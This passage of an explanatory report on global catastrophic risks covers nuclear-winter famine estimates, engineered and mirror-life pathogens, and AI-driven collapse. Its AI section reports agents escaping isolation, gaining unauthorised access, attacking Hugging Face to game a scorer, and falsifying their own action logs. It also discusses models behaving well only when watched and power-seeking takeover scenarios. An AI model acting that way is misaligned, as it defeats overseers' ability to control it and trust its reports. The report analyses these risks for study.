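Ross points out that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories usually find severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories usually doubt it. This is a good reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence of how high soot rises. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* adds that few researchers work on the subject, that many studies share the same modelling data, and that outsiders cannot easily obtain the Los Alamos data and code. A United Nations scientific panel has a mandate to study the question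 but has not yet produced findings. It is expected to publish its assessment in 2027, the first UN study of the question since 1988.

### Cooling and crop loss

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University studied how soot from a nuclear war could cause famine. They used a climate model to simulate six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, and fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. The average temperature over farmland fell by up to 1.5 °C in the smallest case and 14.8 °C in the largest. The cooling lasted more than ten years.

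A different climate model also produces cooling but casts doubt on how long it would last. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025) simulates the effects of 12 million to 24 million tonnes of soot using a Canadian model. It shows prolonged cooling and less rain, but the soot disappears much sooner than in earlier work, and some land briefly warms in the first summer. Robock, who reviewed the paper, asked for an explanation of both results. Another reviewer noted that most cases had only three simulations each.

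In the Rutgers-led study, 5 million tonnes of soot reduces the calories from maize, rice, wheat and soybeans by 7% over the first five years. With 47 million tonnes they fall by up to 50%, and with 150 million by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Even a 7% loss would be larger than any annual shortfall since records began in 1961. Fish catches fall less, but the world's crop harvest weighs 24 times as much as its wild fish catch, so fishing cannot fill the gap.

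The crop model leaves out killing frosts, the loss of pollinators and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would reduce harvests further. It also omits the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground because hot soot destroys ozone. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) examines that light as a separate danger to people. However, the model may overstate the losses in other ways, because it assumes that farmland stays where it is now and that farmers do not switch to hardier varieties.

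### How the famine figures depend on trade

The team then estimated how many people each country could feed.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
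| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is usually described as a war between the United States and Russia, but it also includes attacks on China, Japan, France, Germany and Britain. The widely quoted estimates of more than 2 billion and more than 5 billion deaths come from these rows.

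The final column assumes that all international food trade stops, that stored food runs out in the first year, and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock while animals get the rest. It also assumes that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to everyone else. These assumptions are not predictions of how people would behave. The calculation uses the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion and does not subtract people killed by the bombs.

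The assumption about trade matters most in the smaller wars. In the same calculation, stopping trade in 2010 with no war would leave about 5% of people, or some 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the first row, where animal feed redirected to people offsets part of the loss. If the whole world shared its food equally, wasted none at home and ate all the grain now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The estimate of 2.5 billion deaths therefore depends largely on assumptions about what governments would do.

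Equal sharing is very unlikely. Between 720 million and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though the world produced more than enough food. Russia and the United States, both major exporters, would suffer some of the worst crop losses and would have strong reasons to keep what they grew. Some trade would probably survive, so the true figure should lie between the two extremes.

The largest scenario uses 4,400 warheads, while the National Academies' largest baseline war uses 2,000. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, the smaller war would produce 150 × 2,000/4,400, or about 68 million tonnes, instead of 150 million. The reduction would be smaller if attackers hit the densest cities first. Both 68 million and 150 million tonnes exceed the 47 million at which equal sharing of food could still feed everyone.

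### Food with little sunlight

Adaptation researchers reply that a famine on this scale would happen only if people did too little to prevent it. Governments could ration stored food from the first week, slaughter most livestock and give the feed to people. Farmers could plant cold-tolerant crops, move cultivation towards the tropics and build greenhouses. Some foods need little or no sunlight, including mushrooms, certain seaweeds, sugar made from wood and other plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on methane or hydrogen.

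The amount of food that would have to be replaced depends on the amount of soot. In the largest scenario, the calories available fall by 77% even after people eat half of the livestock feed. The world supplied 2,855 kilocalories per person per day in 2010, so about 655 would remain. Reaching 1,911 kilocalories would take about 1,250 more, equal to 44% of the world's food supply before the war. New industries and farms would have to supply that within about a year, before existing stocks ran out.

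Factories for bacterial protein need electricity, steel, spare parts and trained staff, much of which would have to cross borders. Seaweed farms need rope, boats and fuel. Countries in the tropics, where some crops would still grow, would need seed from elsewhere and a reason to export the harvest. These plans depend on working ports and on governments that keep trading when their own people are hungry.

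That makes adaptation most promising in wars that leave most industry intact. After a war between India and Pakistan, the factories of Europe, East Asia and the Americas would still be standing, and a few early agreements to keep shipping grain could save hundreds of millions of people. After a war that destroyed cities in seven industrial countries, the same technologies would work only on a much smaller scale, though they could still do a great deal to keep particular countries functioning.

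### How likely a nuclear war is

If the chance of a nuclear war is 0.5% in any year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.995^100, or about 61%. That leaves a 39% chance of at least one war. Multiplying 0.5% by 100 would give 50%, which is too high because it counts a century with two wars twice. An annual risk of 0.1% gives 9.5% for the century, and 1% gives 63%.

The historical record doesn't show which of these is right. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. The formula for the survival limit in the previous section puts the annual risk at no more than 2.303/77, or about 3%. An annual risk of 3% would mean a 95% chance of war in a century, but the record is also compatible with a risk of 0.05% a year.

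Near misses seem to offer more evidence. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health (2026), as quoted by Common Dreams, found records of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. The two counts shouldn't be added into a total of near-wars, because a bomber that crashes with a bomb on board can contaminate the land around it without anyone believing that an attack has begun.

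The 21 close calls amount to one every three years. If every nuclear war began with a close call, an annual risk of 0.5% would mean that each close call had a 1.5% chance of leading to war. The chance of getting through all 21 without war would then be 73%. If each had a 10% chance of leading to war, it would be 11%. A 10% risk per close call is therefore doubtful, but we can't tell from the record whether the risk was 1.5% or 0.1%.

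Close calls show that the first step towards an accidental war keeps happening, so safety depends on later checks. A simple count of close calls doesn't separate the checks that worked as designed from those that worked by luck, and it may miss incidents that governments kept secret. Survivorship bias matters little because a nuclear war would leave people alive to record it.

Most nuclear wars would not cause a worldwide famine. Suppose, for illustration, that one in four burned many dense cities, and that in half of those the soot rose high enough to cause severe cooling. With a 0.39 chance of nuclear war over a century, the chance of such cooling would be 0.39 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 5%.

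### Arsenals, New START and AI in command

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s and had fallen to about 12,500 by 2023. Russia held 5,889 of these and the United States 5,244. According to Ross, almost every nuclear-armed state is now modernising or expanding its forces, and the new US Sentinel missile should remain in service until about 2075.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and the two governments had already used the one extension the treaty allowed. The treaty had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, or 3,100 in total, fewer than the 4,400 in the largest famine scenario. Both countries have more warheads in storage and can load some of them onto existing missiles, so the end of the limits makes the larger scenarios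 more feasible.

Artificial intelligence could affect whether a nuclear war starts through warning systems, advice to commanders or, in the extreme, control of a launch. The Lancet Commission includes the use of nuclear weapons by AI among the possible routes to war. The *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026* lists AI in military decision-making as one of five major threats, according to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025). In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not bind other states or settle how far AI may shape the information a commander sees.

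A warning system can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5% a year and every war began with a surprise attack, an attack would come on about one day in 73,000. An AI system that detected every real attack and raised a false alarm on only one day in 1,000 would raise about 73 false alarms for each true one, so any given alarm would have a 1.4% chance of being real. Better AI could reduce the false alarms, but it would increase the danger if commanders trusted it enough to skip the checks that exposed earlier mistakes, or if faster systems left no time for them.

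### What kind of end it would be

In the largest scenario, the war directly kills 360 million people, or about 5% of the population in the study. That is below the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. Including famine deaths raises the share to about 80%, so the war's global severity depends largely on the disputed effects of soot. The collapse of trade could also starve many people, even if soot didn't block sunlight.

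A war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would probably cause civilisation to collapse. Most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people by the end of the second year, and bombs would have destroyed much of the industry that the rest of the world relies on. At 37 to 47 million tonnes, collapse is possible but depends on whether trade survives. A war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot would devastate South Asia but would be unlikely to bring down civilisation elsewhere.

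The case for an unrecoverable collapse is much weaker. Even in the worst case in the table, more than a billion people could survive, or about one billion if the direct deaths are added to the famine deaths. Most of the soot would clear within a few decades at the longest, and farming could resume. Survivors might still fail to rebuild, but lack of sunlight would not be the cause.

Extinction is less likely still. In the famine models' largest scenario, Australia can still grow enough wheat to feed its people, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. Refugees, lost imports and ultraviolet light would make life much harder in both, but are unlikely to kill everyone there. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the Lancet Commission calls nuclear conflict one of two threats that could cause extinction, but the famine models do not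 support so strong a claim.

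## Engineered diseases

An engineered disease is caused by a virus, bacterium or other agent that people have deliberately altered or built. Natural pandemics have never come close to ending a worldwide civilisation, so the danger depends on whether engineering can remove the limits on natural diseases.

Evolution and chance both limit how dangerous natural diseases become. A virus that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection often works against strains that are both very deadly and very contagious. A natural disease also has to acquire its traits through random mutations, and it usually starts in one place. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that each extreme trait already exists in some disease. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, the 1918 influenza reached almost every human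 community, and chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population. No known disease combines all these traits, but a designer could aim for a combination that evolution would be unlikely to produce.

States have altered diseases to make them more dangerous. The Soviet weapons programme, for example, developed agents that were deadlier and harder to treat. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon capable of causing human extinction, although the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to wipe out humanity.

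### How far an epidemic spreads

The reproduction number R is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. R₀ is the value of R at the start, when nobody is immune or taking precautions.

R also determines the share of the population, z, that an unchecked epidemic eventually infects. Over the whole epidemic, the average person has Rz contacts that could infect them. If these contacts happen at random, the chance of having none is e^(−Rz). Only people who have none escape infection, so

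z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

Because z appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value for z and keep putting the result back in. For R = 3, a guess of 0.9 gives 1 − e^(−2.7) = 0.933. Putting in 0.933 gives 0.939, and the answer soon settles at 0.94, which means the disease infects 94% of people without countermeasures.

A disease that spreads before symptoms appear is much harder to stop, because people infect others before health workers isolate them. Suppose each infected person infects an average of three others (R = 3), and health workers isolate 80% of infected people, but only after each has caused half the infections they would have caused without isolation. Isolation then prevents 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of infections, R falls to 1.8, and the epidemic infects 73% of people. If health workers isolated the same 80% before they had infected anyone, R would fall to 0.6 and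 the outbreak would die out.

| Infections prevented | Share infected if R starts at 3 | Share infected if R starts at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 58% | 92% |
| 60% | 31% | 84% |
| 70% | No large epidemic | 67% |
| 85% | No large epidemic | No large epidemic |

The equation assumes that people mix at random, that infection gives lasting immunity and that countermeasures stay in place. If a country halves R from 3 to 1.5 and lifts its restrictions after 58% of people have been infected, R becomes 3 × 0.42, or about 1.3, and a second wave begins.

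A disease with R = 3 that killed 30% of those infected, about the same share as smallpox, would kill 28% of humanity, or 2.3 billion people. Even if it killed everyone it infected, about 480 million people would escape infection. With R = 5.5, about 33 million would. Extinction would require something the equation leaves out, such as repeated exposure from animals or soil, or survivors being unable to feed themselves.

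### Two routes to collapse

Collapse could happen with far fewer deaths than extinction. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a disease could cause collapse, called "Wildfire" and "Stealth".

A Wildfire disease kills more than 20% of patients and has an R₀ above 5.5, the top of the likely range for the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Most people could stay at home during such an outbreak, but only if others kept providing food, water, power and law enforcement. If too many of these essential workers died, fell ill or refused to work, households would have to go out for supplies, which would spread the disease and disrupt the remaining services.

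A Stealth disease spreads quickly with mild symptoms or none, then disables or kills people years later. Untreated HIV typically causes death eight to ten years after infection, and a Stealth disease would be similar but spread much faster. By the time doctors recognised the danger, most essential workers might already be infected.

COVID-19 tested some of the links in these two chains.

| Link | What COVID-19 showed |
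|---|---|
| The disease escapes containment | It spread from one city with an R₀ of about 2.8. China suppressed it for nearly three years but could not stop Omicron |
| Vaccines come too late | Developing vaccines and delivering them to a billion people took 586 days. Omicron infected about half of Europe within 100 days of its discovery |
| Essential workers catch it | Many did so at particularly high rates. N95 masks blocked 79–90% of virus particles when people wore them correctly, and 57–86% when they wore them loosely |
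| Workers stay at home out of fear | It gave little evidence, because the disease killed only about 0.25% of humanity |
| A hidden disease spreads unnoticed | People without symptoms passed it on, and many others denied the threat. But it also made people ill quickly, so doctors noticed it |

Partial protection can fail over time. If a worker has a 5% daily chance of infection and a mask cuts that by 85%, the daily chance falls to 0.75%. Over 200 working days, the chance of infection is still 78%. Gopal and colleagues therefore recommend powered respirators that supply filtered air. They estimate that such filtration cuts the risk nearly 10,000-fold, which would leave the worker with about a 0.1% chance of infection over the same period.

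The evidence is weakest on whether fear would keep workers at home. Gopal and colleagues argue that false rumours could do so even if the risk were low, but they also list how a disease's death rate affects people's willingness to work as an open question. European civilisation survived the Black Death, but most people then lived close to the fields that fed them. A Wildfire outbreak could plausibly bring down individual countries, but it is less clear that it would bring down all of them, because some could close their borders early or protect their workers better.

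In the Stealth scenario, the long delay before symptoms hides the disease but also gives researchers time to develop a treatment if somebody detects the disease early. Gopal and colleagues propose sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and looking for any sequence that is rapidly becoming more common. This could detect a new disease before anyone fell ill, but governments would still have to persuade healthy people to take precautions.

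### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once, so such an organism could only come from a laboratory.

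In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues). Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally kills them, but mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked.

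Outside the body, mirror bacteria would be immune to the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. They could live on nutrients that have no handedness, although they would find less food than ordinary bacteria do. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat all forests and farmland with them.

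The final-size equation describes a disease that runs out of people to infect, so it would not apply to such an organism. Bacteria living in soil and animals could go on infecting survivors for generations. They might also destroy crops, so the same organism could both cause a collapse and prevent recovery.

No one has made a mirror bacterium, so arguments about its dangers rely on extrapolation. Nobody knows, for example, whether it could outcompete ordinary bacteria in the wild. Speakers at a National Academies workshop said that natural barriers may make it hard to create a self-replicating mirror organism, and that experts' risk assessments differ widely. British scientific advisers have said that the mirror structure might also hinder some mechanisms of infection, according to the Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on kz24.news.

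Experts also disagree about how soon anyone could build a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues wrote that one was probably at least a decade away. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who works on mirror-image biological systems, told Chemistry World that he supported their caution but did not expect a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (*Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*). Hunt (2024) wrote in *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life* that building one within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

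The 38 scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support such work. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes a warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers in March 2026 and a call by UNESCO's bioethics committee for a global moratorium. In July the United States prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists met in Singapore in late September to work on further recommendations. There is still no binding global ban, and many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded work.

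The remaining disagreement is over where research should stop. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and some of the methods for making them would also help someone build a mirror cell. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. That is a good reason to restrict the final steps towards a mirror cell now, even though the danger is unproven. Restricting all mirror chemistry would block much more useful research, and the scientists did not recommend it.

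### What AI adds

AI could help with biological misuse by teaching beginners laboratory skills or by helping experts design something new. The best experiment so far tested only the first of these. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups, with 77 allowed to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 allowed only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

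Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that AI made people worse at the work, since the result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without AI, though this difference could also be due to chance. A larger share of the AI group reached each stage for 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate a 1.4-fold improvement with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

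The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It tested models from the summer of 2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. It is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect from those models on those beginners, but it cannot rule one out with later models or more skilled users.

AI developers test their models' knowledge of biology. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 publications from OpenAI and Anthropic among the evidence that models do well on such tests, but warn that high scores may overstate how much the models help in a laboratory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the danger from expert use in January 2026. According to The Straits Times, he argued that an AI system more powerful than any then available could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror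 bacterium. The trial provides no evidence against his claim, because none of its tasks involved designing a new organism.

### How likely is extinction?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue, much as Bostrom does, that doubts about a very low estimate of the chance of human extinction from engineered disease are a reason for more concern. They use the words "extremely low" in making this argument, and reviews sometimes cite those words as their rating of the chance. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century.

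Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer several rough estimates. Multiplying their annual figures by 100 gives the chance per century.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance |
|---|---|
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous viruses | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 per century |
| Extrapolation from past wars | 1 in 20,000 per century |
| Extrapolation from past terrorism | 1 in 7,000 per century |
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference | 1 in 50 by 2100 |

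Ord's figure is about 240 times the terrorism estimate but less than twice the survey's. The main gap is therefore between estimates calculated from past events and those based on judgements about future technology. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their historical models omit advances that would let many more people build advanced weapons, which they consider the main source of future risk.

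The calculations also depend on guesses. The research estimate assumes that one in 10,000 pandemics from such work would lead to an existential catastrophe, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary". Changing this figure to one in 100 would raise the upper estimate from 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 125 per century. Different definitions explain less of the gap between this estimate and Ord's, because both include permanent collapse as well as extinction.

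Assessors can also make the mistake of quoting a conditional figure as today's risk. Gopal and colleagues suggest that the annual chance of a deliberate Wildfire release could range from low single-digit to low double-digit percentages, but only if the genetic blueprint for such an agent becomes widely available and suppliers still sell DNA without screening orders.

The historical estimates are too low if biotechnology keeps becoming cheaper and easier to use. But 1 in 30 looks too high as the chance of extinction alone from a disease that spreads only from person to person, because some people would escape infection even if the disease killed everyone it infected. A figure that high would be easier to defend if it also covered permanent collapse, or organisms that persist in the environment, such as mirror bacteria.

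## Artificial intelligence as a cause of collapse

An AI system could help to end a civilisation without being conscious or hostile. This could happen in four main ways. The operators of a capable system could lose control of it. People could deliberately use AI to seize power or cause destruction. Companies and states could deploy unsafe systems because they fear falling behind their rivals. Or people could hand over economic, political and cultural power to AI systems so slowly that no single decision looks dangerous.

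Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the danger comes from a combination of properties, including capability, autonomy (acting without human approval), access to networks and machines, and weak safeguards. The combination differs between pathways to collapse. For example, an AI system used by a terrorist needs little autonomy because the terrorist supplies the intent.

| | Loss of control | Deliberate use | Unsafe deployment under competition | Gradual disempowerment |
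|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Plans better than the people guarding it | Gives a small group the power of an army or a large team of experts | Good enough to sell, but not reliable enough for the job | Does most work more cheaply than people |
| Autonomy | High | Can be low | Grows as firms remove slow human checks | Can be moderate, with people approving each step |
| Access | Computers and money, later factories and power supplies | Weapons, police or government | Power grids, banks, hospitals, armies | Most jobs, public offices and media |
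| Failed correction | Nobody can detect, stop or replace it | Courts, soldiers and rivals cannot resist | Nobody will pause first | People lose the income, votes or skills they would need to reverse the process |
| Worst end state | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Permanent dictatorship, or a collapse | Collapse, or loss of control | Permanent disempowerment |
| Link with least evidence | From escaping control to defeating humanity | That the regime could never fall | From local failures to a worldwide one | That people could never reverse it |

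### Loss of control

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals directly, so it may end up with goals they did not intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that a system with unintended goals and the ability to plan could seek power over people, because money, computing capacity and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal.

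Such a system could spread by copying itself to other computers, stealing or earning money, and paying or deceiving people to work for it. Carlsmith stresses that each of these has limits. Hacking would have to get past the security measures of the time, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. Many competing systems could also together leave people without influence, even if no single one took control, just as chimpanzees have no say in a world that no single human rules.

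Correction could fail because a system that can tell when people are watching may behave well only until it no longer has to. Recovery could fail because the system, unlike radioactive contamination, would resist being removed. If copies were running on enough computers, people might have to live with them unless they shut down the internet or destroyed every existing computer. Doing either could cause an industrial society to collapse, though it could probably recover.

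### Deliberate use and permanent dictatorship

Bill Gates told NBC in September 2026 that people with bad intentions could use AI to cause a billion deaths, according to the Korean-language report *빌 게이츠 “AI로 10억명 사망할 수도”…석학들도 ‘인류 멸망’ 경고* (김, 2026). Losing that many people, about 12% of humanity, would be a global catastrophe, but seven billion would survive. The most discussed means is an engineered disease, and the evidence on whether AI helps people create one is still mixed.

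People could also use AI to take power and keep it. Past dictators needed soldiers to obey, officials to collect taxes and workers to produce, and any of these groups could refuse. A government with AI systems in all three roles could ignore a strike or a mutiny, and it could monitor everyone at once. The systems could also keep enforcing a ruler's orders after his death, which is when many dictatorships are weakest.

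A dictatorship would also have to outlast or absorb its foreign rivals. Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues describe how it might do so in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). If AI systems took over AI research, years of progress could happen in months, and a slight early lead could become decisive. They warn that such a lead could severely weaken checks and balances within and between states.

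The hardest claim to support is that the regime would be permanent. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its annual risk would have to be about 1 in 1,400. AI would therefore have to prevent coups, rebellions, succession disputes and its own technical faults almost perfectly. Existing surveillance states show that a government can watch a large population, but they are much too young to be evidence that one can hold power for a thousand years.

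### Unsafe deployment under competition

Safety work takes time and money, so a developer that skips it can release a product sooner. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to start using risky systems first, which puts pressure on the others to follow.

Suppose nine of ten developers are careful, each with a 0.1% annual chance of releasing a system that causes a disaster, and the tenth has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.95, or 5.9%. If the careful nine eliminated their risk, the total would fall only to 5%. If competition instead pushed each of them to 1%, it would rise to 13%. Assessing only the average developer, or the best one, will miss most of the danger.

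A faulty AI system in one bank or power grid does local damage, and people can usually switch back to something older. Such failures could cause collapse only if many essential services depended on the same few models, and so failed together, and nobody had kept the older methods working. There is good evidence of competitive pressure, but none so far of a failure on that scale.

Competition also speeds up the automation of AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that as people withdraw from the research, they may lose the chance to notice problems and the skill to fix them, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026).

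### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without a sudden jump in AI capability or an openly hostile system. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and it has to listen when they protest. That reason weakens if AI systems do the work.

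The changes can reinforce each other. Firms that replace their staff grow richer and can lobby for rules that favour further replacement, while AI systems that write most news and entertainment shape what voters think of those rules. Each step may look sensible to the person who takes it, because a company that refused to automate would lose customers, and companies would leave a country that refused.

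*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a harsher version, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to survive. But an economy that productive could feed everyone, so this version also depends on a separate claim, that governments would fail to tax and share the output. That is possible, especially if people have already lost political influence.

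*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in gradual scenarios and observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because a slow process leaves time to react. Mass unemployment might bring strikes, new taxes or limits on automation long before people lost the power to act. Kulveit and colleagues have good reasons to expect pressure towards disempowerment, but they have no historical case in which a whole society handed its power to machines and could not take it back.

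### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. His calculation covers only AI systems that seek power against their developers' intentions, so it leaves out deliberate misuse and most of gradual disempowerment.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Events since |
|---|---|---|---|
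| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best people at important tasks | 65% | 65% | Much more likely |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Close to settled |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | Some support |
| Some of those deployed seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Has not happened |
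| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | No direct evidence |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A question of values |

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises. He had already called his numbers unstable in the original. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results between about 1% and 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

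If the first two premises are now treated as certain and the others are unchanged, the product is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9%. This shows how much those two premises had lowered the total, but it isn't an updated estimate, because the other four also depend on what kind of system exists and how soon it arrives. If capable systems arrive in the 2020s instead of the 2060s, there is much less time to learn how to make them safe.

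The probability of the fifth premise, a worldwide takeover, should be estimated on the assumption that powerful and badly controlled systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who gives it 5% instead of 40% because a takeover sounds far-fetched counts the same doubts twice and cuts the total to 0.6%. A catastrophe can also happen even if one of the premises is false, which is why Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower limit.

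### What the evidence from 2026 shows

In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found strong evidence that AI systems exploit loopholes in their instructions, but no public example of a system seeking power against its developers' wishes. The events of July 2026 came much closer to being such an example.

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) could exploit software flaws. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

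The agents were trying to get a passing score. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. Others gathered information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained successful falsifications, all small.

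The agents acted for days without approval, gained access they weren't supposed to have, coordinated in large numbers and tried to mislead whoever would check their work. This is direct evidence of several steps in the loss-of-control pathway, but it is not evidence that the agents had long-term aims, wanted power over people or could have kept running on their own. Activity fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, although the investigators do not know why so many stopped at the same time.

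The investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data missed some of the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Carlsmith explained in 2021 why such warnings might not be enough. Developers may correct the behaviour they saw but not its cause, so that a system penalised for lying learns to tell only the lies nobody detects. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. Some developers may also continue even after everyone has understood the warning.

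In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off, so the result shows what the model may do without those safeguards but doesn't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

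Capability has grown quickly too. METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, though METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A 50% success rate is also poor for a long plan, since the chance of completing ten such tasks in a row without retrying would be about one in a thousand. Copies of a model that can retry after a failure would do much better, which is one reason the ability to act unnoticed matters so much.

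### An intelligence explosion

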